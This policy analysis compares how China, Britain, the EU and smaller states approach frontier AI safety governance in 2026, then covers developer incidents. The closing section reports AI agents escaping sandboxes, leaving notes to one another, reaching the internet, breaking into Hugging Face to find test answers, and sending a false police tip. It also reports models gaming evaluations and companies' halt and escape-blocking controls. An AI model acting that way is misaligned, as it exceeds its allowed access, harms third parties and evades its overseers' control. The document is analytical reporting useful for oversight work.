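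China also has official testers. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, extended its safety benchmark to frontier risks in February 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Companies can register their models for assessment, and CAICT then issues certificates and publicizes the results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. State-linked testers sometimes publish unfavorable findings about the industry. One found that most of the coding models it evaluated lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. CAICT ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

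### An organization in Shanghai

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On July 16, 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, and eight more soon joined. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 16 members in Asia (counting Russia), 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. The members include Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but not the United States, Britain, Japan, India or any European Union country.

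WAICO has a council that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out. Its three priorities are to build AI skills in developing countries, match countries that need technology with those that can supply it, and support the United Nations. None of these involves testing frontier models or inspecting the companies that train them. In August 2026 the organization was still deciding who would lead it.

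China describes the UN as the "main channel" for governing AI and its own World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) as a "useful supplement", according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025). Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) notes that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, but that WAICO operates outside the UN system. China also proposed a 2024 UN resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, but it did not sign Norway and Finland's call for controls on the most capable models.

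The appeal to developing countries is practical. China has offered them 5,000 places in AI training courses, according to Tsinghua CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), and its companies let anyone download many of their best models. Nobody can block access to a model that is already on a user's own computers. About 70% of the derivative models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, now build on Chinese ones, the Trivium China Podcast reports. Access to American models is less certain. On June 12, 2026, the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its Mythos model to foreigners, and it did not lift the ban until June 30.

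After OpenAI's escaped agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, Hugging Face analyzed the intrusion with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, because the more restricted American models were less useful for the job. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models* suggests that people who build on Chinese technology may come to view China more favorably.

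China's open-weight models appeal to other countries but complicate its effort to lead on safety. TC260 concedes in its framework that users can remove or bypass an open model's safeguards and that the developer can't repair every copy. According to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026), President Xi Jinping urged the World AI Conference in July to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source", while also warning about the technology. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* reports that Beijing may eventually introduce tiered rules for open models. Strict tiers would make the models safer but less attractive to other countries.

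Thirty-six governments have accepted an agreement that China proposed, so China has standing with them on spreading AI. This is weak evidence that they would follow China on safety, because joining brings them training and technology and seems to require very little. China also hasn't yet shown much ability to bring countries together, since its main rivals stayed away.

### "Fear marketing"

In mid-September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on developers to slow the improvement of their models and on democratic and authoritarian governments to coordinate on safety. *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) reported that Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, answered on September 14 that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance. China Daily, a state newspaper, called the proposal a "self-serving bid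 for profit". Other Chinese media described American warnings as "fear marketing" meant to protect the companies' lead.

The suspicion isn't absurd, and some Americans share it. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Amodei's essay also presented AI development as a race between democratic and authoritarian governments, a framing unlikely to win the latter's support.

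But a self-interested warning can still be correct. DuPont expected to profit from limits on CFCs, but the ozone layer was in fact thinning. Chinese officials were also giving similar warnings. TC260 published its concerns about self-improving AI on the same day as Guo's rebuke. A day earlier, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had written that Anthropic's Mythos and an OpenAI model could seriously threaten China's critical information infrastructure. Chen was more worried about American power than about losing control of AI, but an official who thinks Mythos is that dangerous can't easily dismiss Anthropic's warnings as a sales tactic.

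Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China thinks Beijing takes the risks seriously and rejects only the idea that Chinese progress is the problem. China also has a strategic reason to refuse a slowdown, because slowing both countries equally would prolong the American lead. It could catch up if both agreed to stop at a fixed level of capability, so its response to a proposed ceiling would be better evidence of its concern for safety than its refusal to slow down. Trump also rejected a slowdown, so the refusal did little to set China apart.

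### Secrecy, exclusion and chips

China's best reply to critics is that its rules are in force, while the United States has no general federal law on frontier AI. A government that can refuse to approve a model has a good chance of making its companies respect an international limit. That power is much weaker evidence that Beijing would report an accident through the new incident channel, and its delays over COVID-19 give other countries reason to doubt that it would.

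China can also complain that Western governments shut it out. The safety institutes of the United States, Britain and their partners formed their international network without it. In February 2025 China launched its own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Foreign governments can hardly blame China for missing joint tests it was not invited to join. Exclusion does less to excuse the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments, a set of voluntary safety promises from a 2024 summit. None had fulfilled the commitments when AI Frontiers published *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, although compliance in other countries was patchy too.

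The other grievance is American export controls on chips. TC260's framework lists them as a safety risk because they can cut off supplies of hardware and software. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes an industry that is adapting both its hardware and its safety work to limited computing power. A developer short of chips may well prefer to use them for training instead of testing, but it doesn't need chips to publish the results of tests it has already run.

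Critics' strongest argument concerns independent evaluators. Amodei has proposed placing outside monitors inside AI companies, but China has not. It relies on duties for developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing. According to its *AI Safety in China* (2026), Concordia AI runs a public platform for monitoring frontier risks and reported in August 2026 that its risk indices had risen severalfold. So China has at least one private evaluator that publishes unwelcome results, though it doesn't have an employee's access to a developer's systems.

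Open weights partly make up for limited disclosure, because foreigners can test a Chinese model without asking anyone in China. The US Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, tested GLM-5.2 and judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but behind the American frontier. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and in August the model bypassed the institute's sandbox. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the American startup Gray Swan found open models from Z.ai and Moonshot among those that most often exploited loopholes to get a good score, though two models from xAI and Google cheated more than half the time.

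Such tests come after release, when a dangerous model would already be in circulation. They also can't reveal accidents during training or the abilities of unreleased models. Other governments still depend on the developer and Beijing to disclose those.

### Moonshot's sacrifice

On October 23, 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had removed cyberattack material from the model's training to limit misuse. The removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal reduced the improvement by about a sixth.

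In Quek's terms this is a sunk cost, because Moonshot lost some capability at once and gets none of it back by behaving well later. The loss could matter commercially, since skills that help an attacker also help a security team, and Hugging Face had used a Chinese model for security work in July. But a model that scores 81% is still good at hacking, and anyone who downloads it can try to train the missing skills back in.

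Moonshot also had reasons other than conscience to do this. A week before the release, the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would prohibit malicious-code generation and restrict the discovery of software vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). A week is probably too short to retrain a large model, but the draft cybercrime law had already indicated a move toward similar restrictions. Lawfare reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said sanctions over Chinese models were "on the table".

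Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that Moonshot cares about misuse (the numbers here are invented). If 60% of developers that care about misuse would make such a cut, and only 10% of those that don't, seeing the cut should raise the observer's estimate to 86%. If new laws and the threat of sanctions would increase that 10% to 40%, the estimate should rise only to 60%.

Outsiders can check only part of Moonshot's claim. They can download K3.1 Pro and test its hacking skills, but the score of 90.5% presumably comes from a version that Moonshot never released, so they can't tell how much the company gave up.

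In August, by contrast, Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 on safety grounds. A researcher at Concordia AI said that, to the best of their knowledge, this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay by safety, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). The weights were public by late October. The delay set Z.ai back about two months in a fast-moving market, and anyone could verify it from the dates, unlike Moonshot's test scores.

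Two Chinese developers sent costly signals within three months. Both signals are better evidence about the companies than about the Chinese government, which may have prompted Moonshot's signal and could forbid the next one. Moonshot could make its signal more convincing by letting a foreign safety institute test both versions of its next model before release. The company would probably need the government's permission, so the offer would also give other countries some evidence about the government.

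## Britain, the European Union and smaller states: leading without the largest developers

Britain's AI Security Institute, which already tests American and Chinese models, would be a likely choice if Moonshot invited a foreign institute to test its next model. Britain's claim to lead on AI safety depends on that expertise and on its ability to bring rivals together. The European Union has a binding law, while Norway, Finland and Singapore have relied mainly on having no leading developer to protect.

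### Why the United States and China both signed at Bletchley

In November 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak invited governments and AI companies to a summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's list of participants includes China, Brazil, India, Kenya and Saudi Arabia as well as Britain's usual allies. Twenty-eight governments signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Britain and the United States each announced a safety institute, and South Korea and France agreed to host the next two summits. The participants also backed an international panel of scientists, led by the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio, to report on AI risks.

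In *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, Cuéllar (2023) called the summit's progress "nothing less than a major diplomatic achievement". Cuéllar was head of the Carnegie Endowment at the time, and its staff had advised the British hosts. The article overstates what China accepted by describing a joint commitment to test models before release. The declaration that China signed was vaguer, saying that developers had a strong responsibility to make their systems safe, for example by testing them. On the second day, a smaller group of governments that did not include China agreed to work with companies on testing before release.

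The declaration's vagueness probably explains much of its success, because neither the United States nor China had to change anything to sign it. Biden's executive order had come out two days before the summit, so the declaration suited American policy. China gained a place at the start of a process that could easily have begun without it, as the network of safety institutes did a year later. Britain was also a convenient host because it was close enough to the United States for the Americans to trust it, and had much less to gain than they did from holding back Chinese AI.

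Britain could not repeat this once the United States, its most important guest, lost interest under a different president. Britain still had its institute and its diplomats when the United States refused to sign the Paris declaration in 2025.

### Access to models, and its price

The British institute grew out of a taskforce that received £100 million in 2023 (Kraus 2025, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*). The most recent budget provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defenses and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, on top of an earlier £200 million (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). Only part of that money will go to the institute, but in Quek's terms Britain has still paid both a sunk cost and several years of installments.

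The money has paid for expertise, which has helped the institute get access to models before the public does. Its December 2026 report on monitoring, for example, includes pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. But developers grant this access voluntarily and could withdraw it.

Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, suggested in September 2026 that this dependence influences British diplomacy. He wrote that special access to American models was partly why the government would want to remain "in lock step with the United States", according to Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*. Britain did not sign the Norwegian and Finnish call for controls on frontier models, although Jones wanted it to sign and then help Washington find a way to accept the call.

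Britain's choices on three international texts are at least consistent with Jones's explanation:

| Government | Bletchley, November 2023 | Paris, February 2025 | Norwegian-Finnish call at its launch, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Signed | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| Britain | Signed | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| China | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| France | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
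| Canada | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Germany | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Finland | Not at the summit | Signed | Signed |

Britain made the same choice as the United States each time. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reports that Britain objected to the Paris declaration partly because it did not offer "enough practical clarity on global governance". That objection is harder to apply to the 2026 call, which asked governments to explore creating an international institution. The three decisions give China some reason to doubt Prime Minister Andy Burnham's description of Britain as an "honest broker", though they don't prove that Britain follows the United States.

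Soon after the Paris summit, the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, although Britain had promised in 2023 to study bias and misinformation. Kraus counts this among the signs that democracies were retreating from AI safety, but allows that the change might be mostly cosmetic.

The institute's later work supports the more favourable interpretation. In a letter to Burnham in November 2026, it said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham published the letter the next day. He had asked for it, timed for an appearance before Parliament, according to enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το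 AI*, a Greek summary of an analysis by Politico. The letter is therefore good evidence only that the institute can deliver bad news when the prime minister wants it.

### The law promised in 2024

In July 2024 Britain's new Labour government said it would seek to place legal requirements on developers of the most powerful AI models. Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* reports that a draft bill was supposed to be ready by the end of 2024 and that a consultation was due in late 2025, but neither appeared. The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's plans for new laws, contained no AI bill, according to Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026*.

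Parliament has pressed the government to legislate sooner. In September 2026 its human rights committee asked for comprehensive AI legislation. The government replied in November by stressing the role of existing regulators, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, but bills from individual members rarely become law. On November 30, Burnham told MPs that common international principles should come before further national legislation, and the government had no timetable for an AI bill.

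The United States did the opposite on ozone, adopting a domestic ban before an international treaty. Britain has a reasonable defense, since most frontier development happens elsewhere and a strict law might lead companies to stop sharing models they now share voluntarily. But Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so British law could reach at least part of one frontier developer. Burnham is also asking other governments to support incident reporting and independent checks that Britain doesn't yet require of AI developers. If Britain had a working system, those governments could see what these measures cost.

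The British government has taken some steps toward regulating AI companies. In the autumn Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the government would consider how to legally require companies to report serious AI incidents, according to *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (Chatham House, 2026). In October the government proposed adding a clause to a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026).

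Britain could enforce such an inspection power on a company in California only if the company valued its British customers and the American government tolerated the inspection. It is uncertain whether the American government would. The United States has threatened 100% tariffs on countries that introduce digital taxes, and its talks with Britain over Britain's digital tax and online safety rules have stalled, according to *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026).

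### The Manchester Compact

Britain will chair the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, in 2027. Burnham wants its members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at their summit that November. It would have four principles:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
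- Independent experts check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that the independent experts could be "embedded within the AI labs", according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. He also said that Britain had no "monopoly on the wisdom here" and was moving into a "convening role". The AI Security Institute will publish proposals for technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026, and Britain has offered other countries the institute's help. That offer could be worth more than the principles, because a government with no testers of its own can't judge whether a developer is complying with an agreement.

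Britain can still bring leading AI companies together. On December 4, executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon came to Buckingham Palace, where King Charles presented AI principles that industry had helped write. One asks developers to share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". The principles aren't meant to shape future regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), so the companies gave up little by supporting them.

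Governments will be harder to persuade. enikos.gr reports that the compact needs both Washington and Beijing to agree, and that people close to the discussions expect one or both to resist formal regulation. Burnham and a few aides worked on the four principles over the weekend before the hearing, and one Labour MP complained that neither Washington nor Beijing knew what Britain wanted from the G20. The Miami summit has no technology session planned. A former British negotiator expects detailed talks only in 2027, though Burnham has conceded that waiting until November of that year would be too late.

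Some officials therefore favor starting with technical standards, which the companies would largely enforce themselves, and leaving a formal agreement for later. The standards could produce results without a treaty, but governments would still depend on voluntary cooperation, as Britain's institute does now.

### What European law requires of frontier developers

The European Union can do something that Britain can't yet do, which is to fine a frontier developer for ignoring its safety rules. The AI Act, in force since 2024, puts special duties on general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". It presumes such a risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. The developer of such a model must:

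- notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will
- evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behavior
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- report serious incidents without undue delay
- protect the model against theft and cyberattack

These duties took effect in August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to fine companies that break them. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, while Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

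European law has influenced American companies without the American government's consent because the European market is large. Its dependence on that market also limits its influence. The EU's AI Act applies to models that a developer puts on the European market, so a model that an American company uses only for its own research may escape it. A developer can also delay or skip a European release. The Act can't oblige the American or Chinese government to do anything.

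The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed another part of the Act but left the duties of frontier developers in place. Duties for "high-risk" systems, such as AI used in hiring or credit decisions, were due to begin on August 2, 2026, and will now begin in December 2027. Companies that build AI into regulated products such as medical devices have until August 2028, a year longer than before. The Commission argued that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready.

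The delay is therefore weak evidence about how the EU would treat an agreement on frontier models. On Downs and Jones's account, it should mostly damage the EU's reputation for regulating employers, banks and manufacturers. However, the delay wasn't the first retreat. In 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models, 18 months after France had proposed covering them. Kraus connects the French reversal with Mistral, a French AI developer that a former minister had co-founded in the meantime. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI, and Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in applying the Act. The Trump administration was also lobbying against the Act. A foreign government could reasonably conclude that the EU softens its rules when European companies or Washington object.

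Civil-society groups attacked the Omnibus as a retreat on digital rights when the Commission proposed it. On frontier AI, the sharper complaint is about enforcement. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp of the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch said in September 2026 that a global agreement would take years to negotiate, while the EU could hold leading developers to account immediately by enforcing its existing laws. A large fine for concealing an incident would address his complaint better than signing another agreement.

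Two months after the postponement, leaders from 20 countries signed the Norwegian and Finnish call alongside Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. That shows they were still willing to join the EU in a public statement, but not that they saw the AI Act as a model, since the call doesn't mention it.

Amending a law is still a slower way to abandon a promise than revoking an executive order, as Trump did with Biden's. The European Parliament and the member governments both had to approve the Omnibus, and companies and foreign officials could follow the negotiations for months. That makes the EU a more predictable partner than the United States, even when it changes its rules.

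### The Norwegian and Finnish call

Neither Norway nor Finland was at Bletchley. In September 2026, after several AI executives had called for slower development, Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre started phoning colleagues abroad. He told reporters that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of their products (Digi.no, *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet*, 2026).

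Støre and Finnish President Alexander Stubb published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on September 21. They asked companies to develop open safety procedures, with mandatory testing before release by evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

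The 20 countries are a varied group that includes Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. South Africa has also joined China's World AI Cooperation Organization, so some governments evidently see no need to choose between the two groups. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the "leadership" of Norway and Finland (Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026)). By Parker and Karlsson's test of recognition by followers, Norway and Finland had gained some standing within a day.

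It is less clear what the governments that followed agreed to do. The call creates no agency and doesn't say which capabilities would trigger a response, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. It asks companies for mandatory testing, but none of the signing governments promises to make testing mandatory. Most of them have no frontier developer that would object. Signing therefore demanded little of them, and it is weak evidence of which governments would accept inspectors or pay for a new institution.

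We can learn slightly more from the countries that stayed out. Among them, the United States and China have the leading developers, Britain has privileged access to American models, and France has Mistral. Each had more to lose than Kenya or Iceland. But Japan and India also stayed out, and Germany signed although it has AI companies of its own, so a stake in the industry can't be the whole explanation.

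Norway and Finland have no AI accidents to explain, and nobody can plausibly accuse them of trying to preserve a lead, which helps them as messengers. Some of their partners are more involved in the AI race. On November 15, Australia, Singapore and the Emirates joined the United States, Britain and five other countries in a pact to protect AI supply chains from "hostile actors" (Tseng, 2026, *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*). China's foreign ministry objected to "exclusive groupings". Norway did not sign the pact, but three days earlier it had agreed with Britain to explore cooperation on military AI as well as on testing and governance (Cabinet Office, 2026, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*). Beijing may therefore consider these countries less independent than they consider themselves.

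### Singapore's proposal for a framework convention

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his country signed the call because AI risks cross borders, so safeguards need international cooperation (The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*). Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan went further at the United Nations six days after the call's launch. The Irish Times reported that he wanted governments to consider "a UN framework convention on AI safeguards", similar to the UN's approach to climate change.

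A framework convention usually sets general aims and a schedule of meetings, and leaves binding limits to later protocols. The ozone treaties followed this pattern, with a convention in Vienna and a protocol in Montreal two years later. Climate took longer, with a convention in 1992 and the first binding targets in 1997. This approach could appeal to governments reluctant to regulate AI, because they could join the first stage without accepting any limit on their companies. However, even a two-year wait for binding limits would be long in AI.

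A convention open to every country might also suit China better than a text written by two NATO members. At the Security Council that week, the Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, called for a "consensus-based global governance framework at an early date". China would risk little by agreeing with Singapore while the United States was certain to refuse, so accepting a draft that included inspections would be better evidence that Fu meant what he said.

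Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, argues that no other body can match the UN's reach. Finlay heads the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and researchers together. All 193 UN members set up the scientific panel that published its first assessment of AI in July 2026, and Finlay compares such shared work to the founding of the UN's aviation agency in 1944, which replaced a patchwork of national rules. The comparison is awkward for small states because the United States, then the strongest aviation power, wanted the agency and convened the 1944 conference in Chicago. The country with the most technology also wanted the IAEA, which grew out of a proposal by President Dwight Eisenhower.

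### Can states outside the race lead?

Smaller states have led on international agreements before powerful states were ready to act. The Nordic countries and Canada had a plan for international controls on CFCs years before the United States supported the idea. Their plan did not cause the US to change its position, but governments that had been working on the problem for years could respond quickly to the change. Norway, Finland and Singapore could do the same for AI by settling in advance what counts as an incident, how quickly a government must report it and who may inspect a developer. South Africa gained influence over the non-proliferation treaty in a similar way, by writing a text that others could use.

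Countries without large AI developers also have an advantage as brokers, because others are less likely to suspect them of commercial motives. When Amodei proposed a slowdown, Chinese media called it a sales tactic, and when DuPont supported limits on CFCs, its European rivals suspected a trick. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, gave a similar warning about AI but had no product to sell.

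However, a state with no frontier developer gives up almost nothing when it calls for restraint, so its restraint can't serve as an example. It may also misjudge what is practical because it can't see inside the companies. Britain's institute is the best remedy available, and Britain has begun to share its knowledge. Under a renewed partnership, Britain and Canada plan to work on compatible security standards and explore testing models together, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership* (2026). Chatham House argues that Britain should use such work to coordinate middle powers. That would be easier if Britain signed the call that many of them have signed.

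The most serious objection to leadership by countries without the largest developers is that they can't make the United States or China comply. But they do have some power over companies if they act together. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer earns 30% of its profit in countries that jointly require independent testing before a model goes on sale there. If the tests cost the developer 2% of its total profit, it will accept them to keep those customers. If the same countries demanded a pause in training that cost it 50%, it would lose less by leaving those markets.

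The EU already has a law that could support such a requirement, and Britain has the testers. Together with the other countries that signed the call, they could probably secure outside testing and incident reports from most leading developers, unless American tariffs made the attempt too expensive. A slowdown would require the agreement of the United States and China.

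## Anthropic and OpenAI: incidents, pauses and the call to slow down

Countries without the largest AI developers could most plausibly get outside testing and incident reports from them, and Anthropic and OpenAI have already offered versions of both. During 2026 each company gave outside evaluators access, published accounts of its accidents and postponed some work on new models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also proposed a worldwide slowdown. Most of this followed the discovery that the companies' models had broken into other organizations' computers, so governments have to judge the offers together with the companies' record.

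### The Hugging Face intrusion

In May 2026 OpenAI began training several research models that it did not plan to release. It ran them in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and gave many of them no internet access. Some of the AI agents got around these restrictions by using an internal server meant for software packages to leave notes for one another and to reach the internet.

In July OpenAI gave its agents a difficult hacking test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and agents stuck on these looked for the answers elsewhere. On July 11 and 12 the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

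Hugging Face noticed the breach first. It announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI system had broken in, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and it told the police, but it did not know whose system it was. OpenAI admitted responsibility five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI says that its own security alert on July 19 led it to the agents, and that it linked them to Hugging Face the next day. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI knew nothing until it saw Hugging Face's announcement. In both accounts, OpenAI learned what its models had done only after Hugging Face had gone public.

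Once OpenAI understood the accident, it told Hugging Face and the public in about a day, as fast as the health regulations require for a dangerous outbreak. The worse failure was that the managers who dealt with the server's breakdown in early July did not know how much an earlier discovery mattered. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet. The managers rebuilt the server and restarted the tests, and the agents soon had a new message board. The FAA had a similar problem with the 737 MAX, where separate groups each had part of the information. A reporting deadline that starts when a company understands its accident would not have helped.

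OpenAI quarantined the model most responsible, delayed major training runs, and promised stronger isolation and more monitoring. According to OpenAI (2026), it also brought in the security firm CrowdStrike and two nonprofits that study AI risk, METR and Redwood Research. The nonprofits published their own investigation on August 26, the same day OpenAI published its investigation.

The repairs soon failed. On September 20 OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models because another research model had gained limited internet access. It resumed them on October 1. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes stricter rules, under which frontier training now runs without live internet access and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

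In October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and called the industry's current path "unacceptable". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, which also reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers that week.

### What Anthropic found in its own records

Two days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic began checking the records of its own hacking tests. It realized the same day that its Claude models might have reached real systems, and it stopped the tests. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed three intrusions, the earliest from April.

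The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth intrusion, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). All four intrusions happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected it to the internet.

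Anthropic then built a filter, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. On October 9, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

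In one of these cases, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune and The Business Times covered the incident in October. The site had marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm, but the police called Anthropic's two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Google and Meta had similar accidents. Google disclosed its accident only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

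| Incident | When it happened | Who found it | When the developer told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face intrusion | July 11–12 | Hugging Face, within days | July 21 |
| Anthropic: first three intrusions | From April | Anthropic, July 23 | July 30 |
| Anthropic: fourth intrusion | January | Anthropic, in August | September 9 |
| Anthropic: false police tip | July | Anthropic, about two months later | October 9 |
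| Google: intrusions at three companies | May | Not disclosed | September 18 |

Anthropic usually published within weeks of finding a problem, but finding one took months. Outsiders often prompted Anthropic to act, as with Hugging Face's announcement, METR's need for transcripts and a newspaper's questions. The number of disclosed incidents is a poor measure of a company's safety, because a developer that never searched its records would have none to disclose.

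How a company explains an incident also matters. Anthropic wrote to Congress that the intrusions were best understood as the result of the setup error, not evidence of misaligned goals. The Soviet delegation in Vienna had similarly stressed the operators' mistakes at Chernobyl over the reactor's design. Anthropic retreated from its letter within months, whereas INSAG took six years to revise its report on the accident.

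The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI under its power to stop unfair or deceptive business practices. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed them, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. According to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony later that month from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies.

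The investigation could make the companies' public promises more credible, because a developer that misleads customers about its safeguards may be breaking the law. But most of what outsiders know about these incidents comes from the companies' own disclosures. If developers expect disclosure to lead to subpoenas, they may search their records less thoroughly, unless a law requires them to search and report.

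### Two essays and three steps

On September 12, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, which could make progress too fast for people to understand and control. The second was that the Hugging Face agents had worked together to attack targets nobody had assigned them. He warned that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents could infect computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

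The essay proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives embedded evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and assess how it trains its models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support, because some kinds of coordination between competitors are legally difficult.
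3. Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

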